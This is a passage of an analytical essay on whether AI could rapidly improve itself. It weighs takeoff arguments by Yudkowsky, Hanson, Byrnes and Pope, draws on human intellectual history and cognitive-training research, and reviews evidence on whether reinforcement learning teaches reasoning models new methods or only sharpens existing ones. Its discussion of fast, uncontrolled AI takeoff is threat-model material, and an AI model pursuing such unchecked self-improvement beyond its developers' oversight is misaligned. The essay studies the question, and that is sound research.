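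Systems have also become much better at difficult problems without this changing. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who cannot form new memories. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* calls the inability to learn continually one of the biggest obstacles to truly general models. The usual remedy is to save notes in some form. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field largely treats continual learning as managing what is in the context.

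For now, whether an AI improves by being used depends largely on what its scaffold saves. This claim is weaker than Benson-Tilsen's conclusion, but improvement by thinking doesn't require the stronger one, because developers have an obvious incentive to save useful work even if a mind wouldn't do so naturally.

A mind that learned from everything it did might still not learn very much. Many chess players learn a little from every game but level off far below the champions. Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to expect improvement to continue, but not to expect each improvement to be as large as the last.

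### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

*“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) reviews a debate about whether an AI's abilities might suddenly start to extend far beyond its training. In it, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, asks what a mind needs to keep improving. He imagines locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with paper and pens. They would come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody had given them any new data.

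Byrnes attributed this to three ingredients: the mathematicians generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Evolution has the same ingredients, with genetic variation in place of ideas. An AI that only generates ideas could still be very useful if people selected the good ones, but without that help it might produce more and more nonsense. An AI with all three ingredients could go far beyond existing human knowledge.

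A language model can already do a small version of this. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* treats the model as an "improvement operator" on its own thoughts. Instead of just writing a longer chain of thought, the model writes several drafts in parallel, distils them, and uses the result to refine its answer. But the distilled text is about one problem, and the procedure doesn't carry it over to the next.

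Byrnes was most interested in selection. A model can use a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs, to determine with certainty whether a proof is correct. But Byrnes pointed out that people built all of modern mathematics from scratch before they had proof assistants. They relied on what he called discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know. One of his examples was Alexander Grothendieck, who felt slow and clumsy beside other mathematicians but rebuilt the foundations of a large part of the subject.

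Discernment can also improve without anyone supplying the right answers. According to Byrnes, people who spend a long time thinking about mathematics get much better at judging which mathematical ideas are plausible and important. This is probably the best candidate for a loop in any of the three arguments. In the notation example, the model tested five ideas, at 40 minutes each, to find one good method. If better judgement meant it had to test only three, its next search would take 120 minutes instead of 200. It would also get more practice at judging ideas, which might improve its judgement again.

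Quintin Pope, an AI researcher whose work Byrnes was answering, put more emphasis on data. He thought one way AI could progress very quickly was by gathering new data, such as results from biology experiments, much faster than people do. If data are the bottleneck, better thinking can speed up progress only a little. Byrnes replied that experiments are the fuel but discernment is "the engine and steering wheel", because someone has to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean. Some scientists make far more lasting progress per measurement than others, and sometimes the data are already in published papers that nobody has analysed properly. These are good reasons to think that better judgement can replace many experiments, though they don't show that it can replace all of them.

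Byrnes also considered the cynical objection that the fields in which people have to rely on discernment, such as moral philosophy and military strategy, make the least progress. He thought there was a little truth in this, but that it was much too strong as stated. The objection is a serious problem for the loop, because a model could become more confident in its judgement without its judgement improving.

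### A separate axis

Byrnes regards this kind of learning as a different way to improve from both scaling and automated AI research. Language models have improved from one version to the next because people gave them more layers, more data and better training. In automated research, AIs would do that work instead. The human equivalent would be early humans breeding or engineering more intelligent descendants. People never did that, but they still went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the brains they had 100,000 years ago.

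An AI could therefore be far along one axis and not the other. A company might use AI to design better successors, none of which learned anything lasting from its own work. Or a model might keep finding better methods for years while its architecture and training stayed the same.

In a later essay, *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes wrote that he did not think a foom required recursive self-improvement, by which he meant an AI redesigning itself. A person learning to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within a few hours without needing a new kind of brain. Byrnes expects a future AI that could work out how to do new tasks itself, so nobody would need to do research to adapt it to each one. Many people instead expect that AIs will eventually do that research. An AI's improvement could still be recursive in the broader sense, since an AI that became a better judge of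 ideas would find its next improvement more easily.

Byrnes does not expect this AI to be a language model. His *You Can't Imitation-Learn How to Continual-Learn* (2026) argued that a model's understanding of new concepts has to be in its weights, so notes would not be enough.

### How fast?

These arguments depend on different assumptions. Yudkowsky's requires that some insights into thinking make further insights easier to reach. Benson-Tilsen's requires that a mind keeps what it learns from its work, and Byrnes's requires that an AI can judge ideas well on subjects where it cannot easily check them. But even if all three assumptions are true, we can't infer from them how fast an AI would improve.

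In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of an AI's self-improvement, because it would include too many jumps and bottlenecks. He still expected it either to fizzle out or to go foom. He thought progress at a pace people could follow was unlikely, because it would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He expected the real foom to come when an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the standard textbook, so his forecast depended more on redesign than on better methods of thinking.

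A commenter objected that someone who cannot make quantitative predictions cannot rule out a foom that takes six months. Yudkowsky replied that we may be unable to predict an asteroid's exact path and still know that it would have to pass through a very small region of space to hit the Earth. He thinks the range of speeds that people could keep up with is similarly small.

Another commenter pointed out that in Yudkowsky's equation, dy/dt = my, the growth rate m can have any value, and no value separates slow growth from fast. This is a better argument than Yudkowsky's. Claiming that an AI will probably miss the range of human speeds requires some reason to think its speed could be almost anything. The first commenter gave a reason to think otherwise, which is that people would do all the early work on the AI and keep making its parts for some time afterwards.

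Readers of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* had made a related complaint. Before Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor, he could calculate how many layers of uranium and graphite it would need to sustain a reaction. Yudkowsky had no such calculation for an AI, so one commenter thought he had shown only that a sudden takeoff was plausible. Hanson pointed him to the economic literature on "endogenous growth", which tries to explain where new ideas come from, and Yudkowsky withdrew his suggestion that economists had neglected the question. The commenter replied that these models had no numbers for minds that learn faster than ours.

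Byrnes does expect a fast rise, but largely for another reason. He thinks human intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack and that researchers may eventually discover. He guesses that once an AI with this core did anything impressive, making it superintelligent would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. If so, the AI would rise quickly mainly because people had found a much better algorithm. The human brain shows that one design can learn an enormous amount, but people took tens of thousands of years to learn it. Byrnes bet in 2025 that the transition to AIs with all three of his ingredients would be more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years.

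In the notation example, finding ten methods took 880 minutes instead of 3,000 because each one shortened the next search by a third. We can't tell from these arguments what that fraction would be for a real AI. If each method shortened the next search by 3%, finding all ten would take about 2,600 minutes.

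## Did human thinking improve itself in this way?

Human history is the best evidence that better methods can greatly increase what a mind can do without changing its design. Byrnes illustrates this in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse* with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs living things and checks on them after 5,000 generations. About 100,000 years ago, Ev designs people with roughly modern anatomy and intelligence. When she returns, they are taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring imaginary worlds without leaving the house. She hasn't changed the design of people, wasps or trees, but wasps and trees never surprised her as much.

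The claim that brains have stayed the same is partly an inference, because nobody can give a reasoning test to someone who lived 100,000 years ago. But there is good reason to believe it. People whose ancestors separated tens of thousands of years ago can all learn to read and do algebra as children, so the capacity must be much older than reading and algebra themselves. The argument is therefore safest for the last 5,000 years or so, when the best-documented changes in how people think took place.

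### Writing, numerals, algebra and experiment

| Date | Invention | How it changed thinking |
|---|---|---|
| About 3300 BC | Writing, in Mesopotamia | People could keep more than they could remember, and check a long account line by line |
| About 2000 BC | Place-value numerals, in Mesopotamia | A few signs could express any whole number, and written arithmetic became routine |
| AD 628 | Brahmagupta's rules for zero and negative numbers, in India | Zero became a number to calculate with |
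| About 820 | Al-Khwarizmi's algebra, in Baghdad | Many different problems reduced to a few standard forms |
| 1591 | François Viète's use of letters for known quantities, in France | One formula could cover every problem of a given form |
| About 1600 to 1665 | Systematic experiment and the first scientific journals, in Europe | People arranged tests to choose between ideas, and strangers could check the results |

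Some of these made difficult thoughts easy. Multiplying XLVII by XXVIII is awkward enough that Romans used a counting board. A ten-year-old can work out 47 × 28 on paper, then find any mistake because every step is written down. Al-Khwarizmi wrote his algebra entirely in words, and one of his problems is to find a square that makes thirty-nine when ten of its roots are added to it. (The root is 3, since 9 + 30 = 39.) In modern notation, we can write this kind of problem as x² + bx = c and solve it for every b and c with a single formula, which is an insight in Yudkowsky's sense.

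Some of these improvements also helped people find later ones. Place-value numerals are of little use without something to write on. Al-Khwarizmi wrote a book on Indian numerals as well as one on algebra. Newton worked out his calculus in the 1660s, about 75 years after Viète used letters to stand for quantities in algebra, and it is hard to imagine Newton doing it in words alone.

But having one good method did not reliably lead to the next. Egyptian scribes wrote for some 3,000 years without adopting place-value numerals, and Greek mathematicians proved deep theorems in geometry without place-value arithmetic or algebraic letters.

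The gaps do get shorter towards the end. It took about 1,300 years to get from writing to place-value numerals, 2,800 more to reach al-Khwarizmi's algebra, 770 to reach Viète's letters and 75 to reach calculus. This looks like a loop that speeds up, but a different list of inventions would give different gaps. The world's population also grew from perhaps a few tens of millions when writing began to about half a billion when Newton was alive, so there were far more people to have ideas.

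The experimental method is the best candidate for having made later discoveries easier, because it is a general way to tell good ideas from bad ones. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes an early count of "outstanding contributions" in eleven fields, including chemistry, geology and mathematics. The count began to rise at the start of the scientific revolution and grew exponentially. But such a count can't separate the effect of better methods from that of more people using them.

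Progress does not always require better thinking. Researchers have run experiments in which each participant improves a paper aeroplane or a basket, then passes it to the next. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that designs can improve along such a chain even when nobody understands why they work, as long as people copy the successful ones. Some of what separates us from people 100,000 years ago could have accumulated the same way.

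*Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* (Derex, 2022) distinguishes between refining techniques that exploit known effects and discovering new effects to exploit. It attributes the open-ended character of human culture to the second process. Copying what works could improve a bow for generations, but it is much less likely to lead anyone from bows to electricity. A loop that runs through understanding seems most important for discoveries of that kind.

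*Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a blog post that consists largely of a conversation with Claude, concludes from the same history that an AI will need people to supply a view from outside. In its account, people improved their thinking by moving parts of it into the outside world, not by examining their neurons. Writing took over memory, then calculation took over step-by-step reasoning, and later computers took over the control of a whole process. The history is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Nobody outside humanity supplied us with such a view, and an AI that can write notes and run programs can also put its reasoning where it can inspect it.

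### Was it a one-time gain?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, thinks human history provides no evidence that an AI's abilities would suddenly shoot up. He accepts that human abilities rose very quickly by evolutionary standards, but attributes the rise to culture ending an unusual waste.

In most species, he argues, animals learn all their lives and then die, and nearly everything they learned is lost. Only small changes in genes reach the next generation. Once people could pass on what they had learned, each generation started from where the last one stopped. Pope estimated the difference as follows:

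1. Suppose a brain updates itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years. That makes about 1.2 billion updates, while evolution makes one.
2. Suppose only one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives in their culture.
3. Culture then still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on treating one update in a brain as worth at least one update by evolution. Pope thinks this is conservative, because brains probably learn more efficiently than evolution does. But one round of natural selection acts on a whole population, and the figure of one in 10,000 is only an assumption. The estimate shows that culture could easily outpace genes, but not how fast we should expect a culture to improve its own methods.

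Pope concluded that AI has no comparable reserve to draw on, because developers put most of their computation into training one large model. They do not use billions of times more computation on what a model learns than on the process that designs it, only to delete the results. He still thought AI could improve quickly, by helping with AI research or gathering its own data, but he expected a smaller relative jump than the one culture gave humans.

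#### The dispute about prehistory

One critic replied that we don't understand what happened with culture well enough to support this. Many animals pass on what they learn. Young animals imitate their parents, and about a tenth of the neurons in some areas of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another perform the same action. If animals could already pass on a lot between generations, it is odd that such a large benefit from culture took so long to appear.

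The critic suggested that the missing ingredient might have been particular content, such as symbolic language. Suppose that repeating one exact string of 128 bits cast a spell that made the speaker much likelier to survive. Plenty of species could transmit 128 bits, but nothing would happen until one of them stumbled on the right string, and then its odds of survival would suddenly jump. If human history was like that, AI could make a similarly unexpected jump.

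Pope answered that the other channels already carry as much as they can. A young chimpanzee benefits from watching its mother, but its own offspring will get about the same benefit, so the advantage never grows. *The transition from animal to human culture* supports this point, finding that animal traditions can spread and last for generations but do not generally improve.

More recent work makes the difference less clear. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures and concluded that neither gradual accumulation nor faithful copying is unique to people. ASU News' account of the research, *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time. Morgan and Feldman argue that human culture is special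 because it is open-ended. That fits Pope's description of a channel that never fills up, but it doesn't answer the critic's question of why the human channel never does.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, studied stone tools from the last 3.3 million years and found that they stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago, roughly twice the age of our species. If they are right, our ancestors were building on one another's improvements for more than half a million years before anyone wrote anything down. Passing on knowledge may have been necessary for later progress, but it did not set off progress that was fast by our standards.

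#### What the jump is evidence for

In *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disputes Pope's claim that evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if civilisation had instead developed slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would surely expect slower progress from AI, so the rapid rise we observe must also be evidence. He adds that each major era has been far shorter than the last: hundreds of thousands of years for *Homo sapiens*, millennia for farming, centuries for industry and decades for the information age. An AI takeoff lasting a few years would continue the pattern.

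Pope replied that evidence has to favour one hypothesis over another. If some general law makes learning systems shoot up in ability, we would expect human abilities to have shot up. But if his account of culture is correct, we would expect the same thing without the law, so the rise in human abilities isn't evidence for or against it. This reasoning is sound, but it works only to the extent that we are confident in his account. Someone who gives that account a 60% chance of being right should still treat the human case as some evidence for the law.

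Byrnes had a better objection, which was that the change was not a single step from no science to some science. He is confident that if Ev left again and came back in another 100,000 years, she would be even more shocked. Pope's argument explains why culture overtook genes, but not why culture has kept producing new methods of thinking, which is the part that bears on whether an AI could improve by thinking.

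Population growth may explain much of the acceleration. A commenter on the dispute noted that technology has advanced roughly in proportion to the number of people alive, and that better technology supported more people. This feedback loop doesn't require anyone to become a better thinker. The equivalent for AI would be running more copies, which takes more chips. Human history therefore shows that open-ended improvement is possible with a fixed brain, but not how much of the acceleration came from better thinking.

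Pope may also have been too quick to rule out a hidden reserve in AI. A language model can spend hours working out how to approach an unfamiliar problem, then lose what it learned when the session ends, like a generation that dies without teaching its children. Saved notes keep some of that learning, but nobody knows how useful the rest would be. If most sessions rediscover things the model's training already covered, keeping everything would add very little.

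### Engelbart's tools for thought

Culture improved human thinking over thousands of years without a plan, but Doug Engelbart tried to do it deliberately. According to *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* (2013), he proposed in a 1962 paper using computers for "augmenting human intellect", by which he meant helping people understand and solve complex problems. His team would use its tools to make better tools. In a single 1968 demonstration, he showed about 1,000 computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

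Hanson raised Engelbart's case in November 2008 because it seemed close to ideal for a takeoff. Tools often help people improve other tools, and sometimes a set of them improves together very quickly. These episodes, which Hanson called storms, usually end soon, and he counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of his century, understood years before others how its parts could improve one another, and led a skilled team. But his team came nowhere near overtaking the rest of the world, which made Hanson doubt that a small team of AIs would.

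Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project was not recursive enough. He thought most of the work in having a good idea happens in parts of the brain that people can't observe. A computer can help someone cut and paste a paragraph, but the argument in it may have come to them in the shower. Suppose Engelbart expected better editing to make people 20% more productive, but overestimated the importance of typing by a factor of ten. The real gain would be 2%, and the tools would do almost nothing for the creative work of inventing better tools.

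Yudkowsky gave another example in which a 50% gain in productivity leads to a further 10%, then a further 1%. Together these multiply to a gain of about 67%, a good return but nothing like an explosion. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it creates only 1% of the progress it uses, then making its own work 50% better adds half a percent to that progress. He argued that to foom, a project has to bring as much as possible of the work that drives its progress inside the self-improvement loop.

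All these percentages were illustrations, since nobody had measured how much Engelbart's tools helped his team invent. Another explanation comes from the computer scientist Alan Kay, who said that Engelbart was trying to make a violin, and most people don't want to learn the violin. *Explaining The Neglect of Doug Engelbart's Vision* accepts that this makes sense for the mass market, where ease of use is essential. But Engelbart's own team did learn to use his tools, so Kay's remark doesn't explain why the team failed to race ahead.

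Yudkowsky's explanation is more convincing for text editing than for thinking tools in general. Like a text editor, algebraic notation doesn't alter anyone's neurons, but it changed which ideas mathematicians could have, not just how fast they could write them down. A tool outside the brain can apparently make the work inside it easier by changing the form of the problem. This suggests that a note giving a language model a better way to represent problems might help it far more than a scaffold that only organises its files.

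Some readers thought Engelbart had succeeded. Engineers need today's computers to design tomorrow's, and the tools he imagined are everywhere. One reader concluded that the foom was already happening, to civilisation as a whole. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity is in a foom compared with the rest of the living world, but wanted to reserve the word for things that are very fast compared with us. The loop Engelbart hoped for did exist, and its speed depended on millions of engineers sharing their work.

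### Can one person learn to think better?

Civilisations improve partly by adding people, so individuals are a better comparison for a single AI. If thinking about thinking worked well, we might expect some people to have trained themselves to think far better than everyone else. Psychologists have tested milder versions of this by training people on one kind of task and measuring whether they improve on others. They usually report the effect in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ test.

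The most hopeful results came from training working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. *Improving Fluid Intelligence with Training on Working Memory* (Au et al., 2015) pooled 20 studies of a demanding memory exercise and found that it raised scores on reasoning tests by 0.24 standard deviations, or three to four IQ points. Later reviews were much less encouraging. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala et al., 2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of working-memory training, chess, music and video games. Memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks. For abilities further from the training, such as reasoning, the average effect was zero after the researchers allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results.

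Teaching people how to reason works somewhat better. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically* (Abrami et al., 2015) combined 341 results and found an average improvement of 0.30 standard deviations on standardised tests of critical thinking, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. But these tests are fairly close to what the courses teach, so this isn't strong evidence that the skills transfer to unfamiliar work.

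Researchers have rarely tested whether training people to avoid biases transfers to other tasks, so there is no good estimate of its average effect. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) found only 12 adequate studies that checked whether the benefits lasted at least two weeks, and only one of those tested transfer to different tasks and settings.

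Years of school do seem to have a broad effect. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018) analysed data on more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. This is a substantial benefit, but it takes a year and usually a lot of help from teachers.

These results are evidence against the idea that a mind becomes generally more capable just by exercising. They are weaker evidence against gains from learning new concepts. Someone who practises remembering sequences gets better at remembering sequences, while someone who learns algebra can use it wherever a problem has the right structure. The studies measured whether people got better at other tasks, but not whether the training made the next improvement easier to find, which a foom would need.

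*AI self-improvement is possible* offers childhood as a more promising example. Human children take longer to grow up than the young of any other animal, and they are slower than most even to learn to walk. The essay argues that such a slow childhood would not have evolved unless it had some important benefit. It proposes that children's brains use simple early systems to build more capable ones, so each of us has already improved from a less than human starting point.

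A commenter on the essay gave a biological explanation instead. Human babies are born with unfinished brains because a larger head would make birth too dangerous. Even if the essay is right about childhood, the improvement levels off. Adults keep learning, but they don't develop minds as far beyond an adult's as an adult's is beyond a baby's. The essay itself raises this objection and links it to Hanson: we don't see people or institutions become vastly more intelligent by improving themselves, so perhaps the returns diminish.

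### Which human limits would an AI escape?

Human improvement may level off for reasons that wouldn't apply to a machine. One is that people die, and their children have to start again. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* examines how, as knowledge accumulates, each generation has to spend more effort learning what is already known before it can add anything. An AI's developer can copy a trained model in minutes, and every copy starts with everything the original learned in training. A thousand copies can also load the same useful note at once, whereas a good teacher may need a year to teach a class one method.

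Communication between people is also slow. We speak two or three words a second, and much of what an expert knows never gets into words. AIs can exchange whole documents almost instantly, but a model that writes up a discovery may leave out the same kind of knowledge, so faster communication wouldn't entirely solve the problem.

Hardware speed is the most dramatic difference, though it is easy to exaggerate. *AI self-improvement is possible* notes that transistors can switch more than ten million times as fast as a synapse passes on a signal. From this and the pace of human development, it estimates that a fully parallel AI could go from below human ability to human ability in between five minutes and a day. However, today's models need billions of operations to produce each word, so the speed of one transistor is a poor guide to how fast a model thinks. Children also learn by dropping things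 and talking to people, and a faster learner would not make objects fall or people talk any faster.

People have had an advantage in making corrections last. Someone who realises that an idea makes no sense can stop believing it for good, and the next edition of a textbook can leave it out. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that the language models of the time could accumulate such corrections only within a single context or through further training by their developers. Notes help, but a note that corrects a mistake doesn't remove the mistake from the weights. A thousand copies of one model will also tend to share the same blind spots, so they may be less likely to notice one another's errors than a thousand scientists with different backgrounds.

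An AI also shares some of our most important limits. It can't see most of its own machinery, it has to judge ideas without knowing the answers, and it often has to wait for real-world results. In another online discussion of whether AI could learn by itself, a commenter described a person who takes a week to design an experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI that takes an hour to design one with a 75% chance. Because both then wait three weeks for the result, the AI gets only twice as many successes per day as the person.

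## Do reasoning models learn new ways of thinking, or use old ones more reliably?

Language models allow a more direct test than human history does, because researchers can keep a copy of a model from before its reasoning training and give both versions the same problems. Suppose a model solves a counting problem 5% of the time before training and 95% of the time afterwards. It may have learned a new method, or it may have had the method all along and rarely used it. The difference matters for foom because reliability can't exceed 100%, so a model that already succeeds once in 20 attempts can become at most 20 times as reliable, whereas a new method can be used to build further methods.

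### How reinforcement learning trains a chain of thought

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes the process in detail. The company started with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and turned it into a reasoning model called R1-Zero without showing it any examples of good reasoning. Each round of training went roughly as follows:

1. The model received 32 questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic.
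2. It wrote 16 answers to each question, each with its own chain of thought. The attempts differed because the software picks tokens partly at random.
3. A program checked the final answers. The model earned a reward for a correct answer and for using the required format, but nothing for the content of its reasoning.
4. The training algorithm compared the 16 attempts at each question. It then shifted the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

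The algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one attempt is right, it scores about +3.9, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of training can't reward a method that never appears in the model's attempts.

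Over 10,400 rounds of training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On the hardest of five levels in another set of competition problems, it rose from about 55% to 90%.

### Habits that nobody taught

R1-Zero also began to write longer chains of thought and recheck its work. In one case, it stopped partway through some algebra, wrote "Wait, wait", and went back over its steps. Words such as "mistake", "check" and "however" became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" hardly appeared at first, turned up occasionally between rounds 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after round 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt at about round 8,200, which may explain some of the spike.

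DeepSeek presented these changes as the model's own discovery of better reasoning strategies. But the base model had been trained on a great deal of text in which people check their work, so it may already have learned to do the same.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested where such habits come from. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 25, 30, 3 and 4 and the target is 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started out poor at the game. After 250 rounds of the same training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

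The researchers looked for four habits in the models' reasoning: checking results, backtracking when an approach fails, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already did all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. To test whether this explained the difference, they fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama matched or beat Qwen.

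Llama improved just as much when every example solution was wrong, as long as the solutions displayed the habits. Examples padded to the same length with meaningless filler did not help. The researchers also got Llama to match Qwen by using 8.3 million tokens of more general mathematical text, which they had selected and rewritten to contain the habits. They had found that checking and backtracking were rare even in web pages about mathematics.

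This experiment comes close to the feedback that a foom needs, because a change in how a model thought made it better at improving. But people chose the habits Llama was taught, and a stronger model wrote the examples. When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two, so it selected among habits Llama already had. The evidence also comes from two small models playing one game, and the researchers expected other tasks to favour different habits.

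### Counting what a model can solve

To distinguish a new ability from a rarely used one, researchers have a model attempt the same problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% but lowers it to zero on the second. Their average pass@k scores would be:

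| Attempts at each problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

With one attempt, the trained model does about four times as well as the base model. With 100 attempts, the base model will probably solve both problems, while the trained model will only ever solve one.

Pass@k measures whether a model gets at least one right answer in k attempts, which can overstate how useful the model is. Someone who needs the answer to the second problem would have to find a right answer among 100 when only about two are right. This is easy with a verifier and may be impossible without one.

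### The evidence for sharpening

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics (using models with 7 to 32 billion weights), programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

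A base model that makes hundreds of attempts might get some answers right by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school-level problems that the base model rarely solved. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the problems. Results for programming were similar, and a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of software tests.

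They concluded that reinforcement learning had made the models better at finding reasoning they could already produce, which researchers call sharpening. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Models fine-tuned on a stronger model's chains of thought, a method called distillation, did better than the base model at every number of attempts. The base models could therefore have learned more than reinforcement learning taught them.

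Experiments in 2026 mostly found the same for ordinary training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) took 29 school-level problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained version solved 19. Thirty problems is a small test, but the team cancelled a longer training run because of the result.

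In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) planted mistakes in worked solutions and trained simple detectors to spot them from the internal activity of a model with one billion weights. The detectors worked about equally well at every stage of training, so the model had apparently not learned to represent mistakes more clearly. But pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, which we would not expect if training had only sharpened existing abilities.

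The most detailed comparison is by Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, who tested 20 published reasoning models against the models they had started from. Yang divided each change in accuracy into three parts:

- **Finishing** means giving an answer before running out of tokens.
- **Reliability** means being right more often among finished answers.
- **Reach** means solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus any losses in the other direction.

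When the models could write only 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing more answers accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting models had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain was in reliability. Reach, the ability to solve problems the starting models could not, never added more than 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. Only five of these successes held up after more attempts or a close reading.

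Yang then looked for individual steps that the starting models might have lacked. In a random sample of physics problems that the trained model got right more often, 26 steps made the difference, and the starting model had written every one of them in some other attempt. In 17 cases, it had written the step in a wrong answer but failed to carry it through. This is strong evidence for sharpening, but all 20 models started from ones that could already write long chains of thought. Reinforcement learning might add more to a model that has never learned to reason at length.

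### The evidence for new methods

Longer training may also add more. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with a recipe called ProRL could solve some problems that the base model missed even after many attempts. ProRL trains for more steps on a wider variety of tasks. Training discourages the model from straying too far from an older copy of itself, called the reference model, which ProRL regularly updates. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL kept extending what the model could solve on some difficult programming problems and unfamiliar tasks, but levelled off on others. Yang's sample included a later version, ProRL v2, whose whole gain in physics came from finishing more of its answers, at least at the length limit used in its training.

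*MATH-Beyond* (2025) set a harder test, using mathematics problems that the base models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Three models trained by reinforcement learning from the same small starting model each solved fewer than 10% of the problems with the same number of attempts. Even that may overstate what they had learned, since the starting model would probably have solved a few of the problems with another 1,024 attempts.

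The clearest evidence for new methods comes from an experiment with an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on rules for replacing strings of letters. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". They had generated all the model's training text, so they knew exactly which steps it had seen. During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and it earned a reward only if that letter was right. It could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time.

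The model first got better at applying single rules. After about 5,000 rounds, it increasingly combined them into shortcuts, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", and reused these shortcuts on other problems. The original model had solved none of 32 problems at the two hardest levels, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After training, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

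The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, to simplify logical circuits. They tested it on four levels of problems that were too long to solve one step at a time, with 40 problems at each level. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also correctly used a shortcut on seven of nine circuits, though the training had never demonstrated or required it.

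Yang's definitions would count much of this as finishing, because the original models failed largely because they ran out of room. But the models learned to finish sooner in different ways. Yang's trained model wrote words such as "wait" and "actually" about half as often, and was no more reliable on problems it could already finish before training. The models in the shortcut experiments found valid ways to do several steps at once, which is closer to what algebraic notation did for mathematicians.

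#### New methods need old parts

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could create new combinations of skills only if the model already had the component skills. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a similar experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Their models first learned to compute functions such as f and g separately, then used reinforcement learning to learn f(g(x)), a combination they had not seen. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models trained on Countdown learned to solve puzzles that had more numbers, and solutions of a different structure, than those they had practised on.

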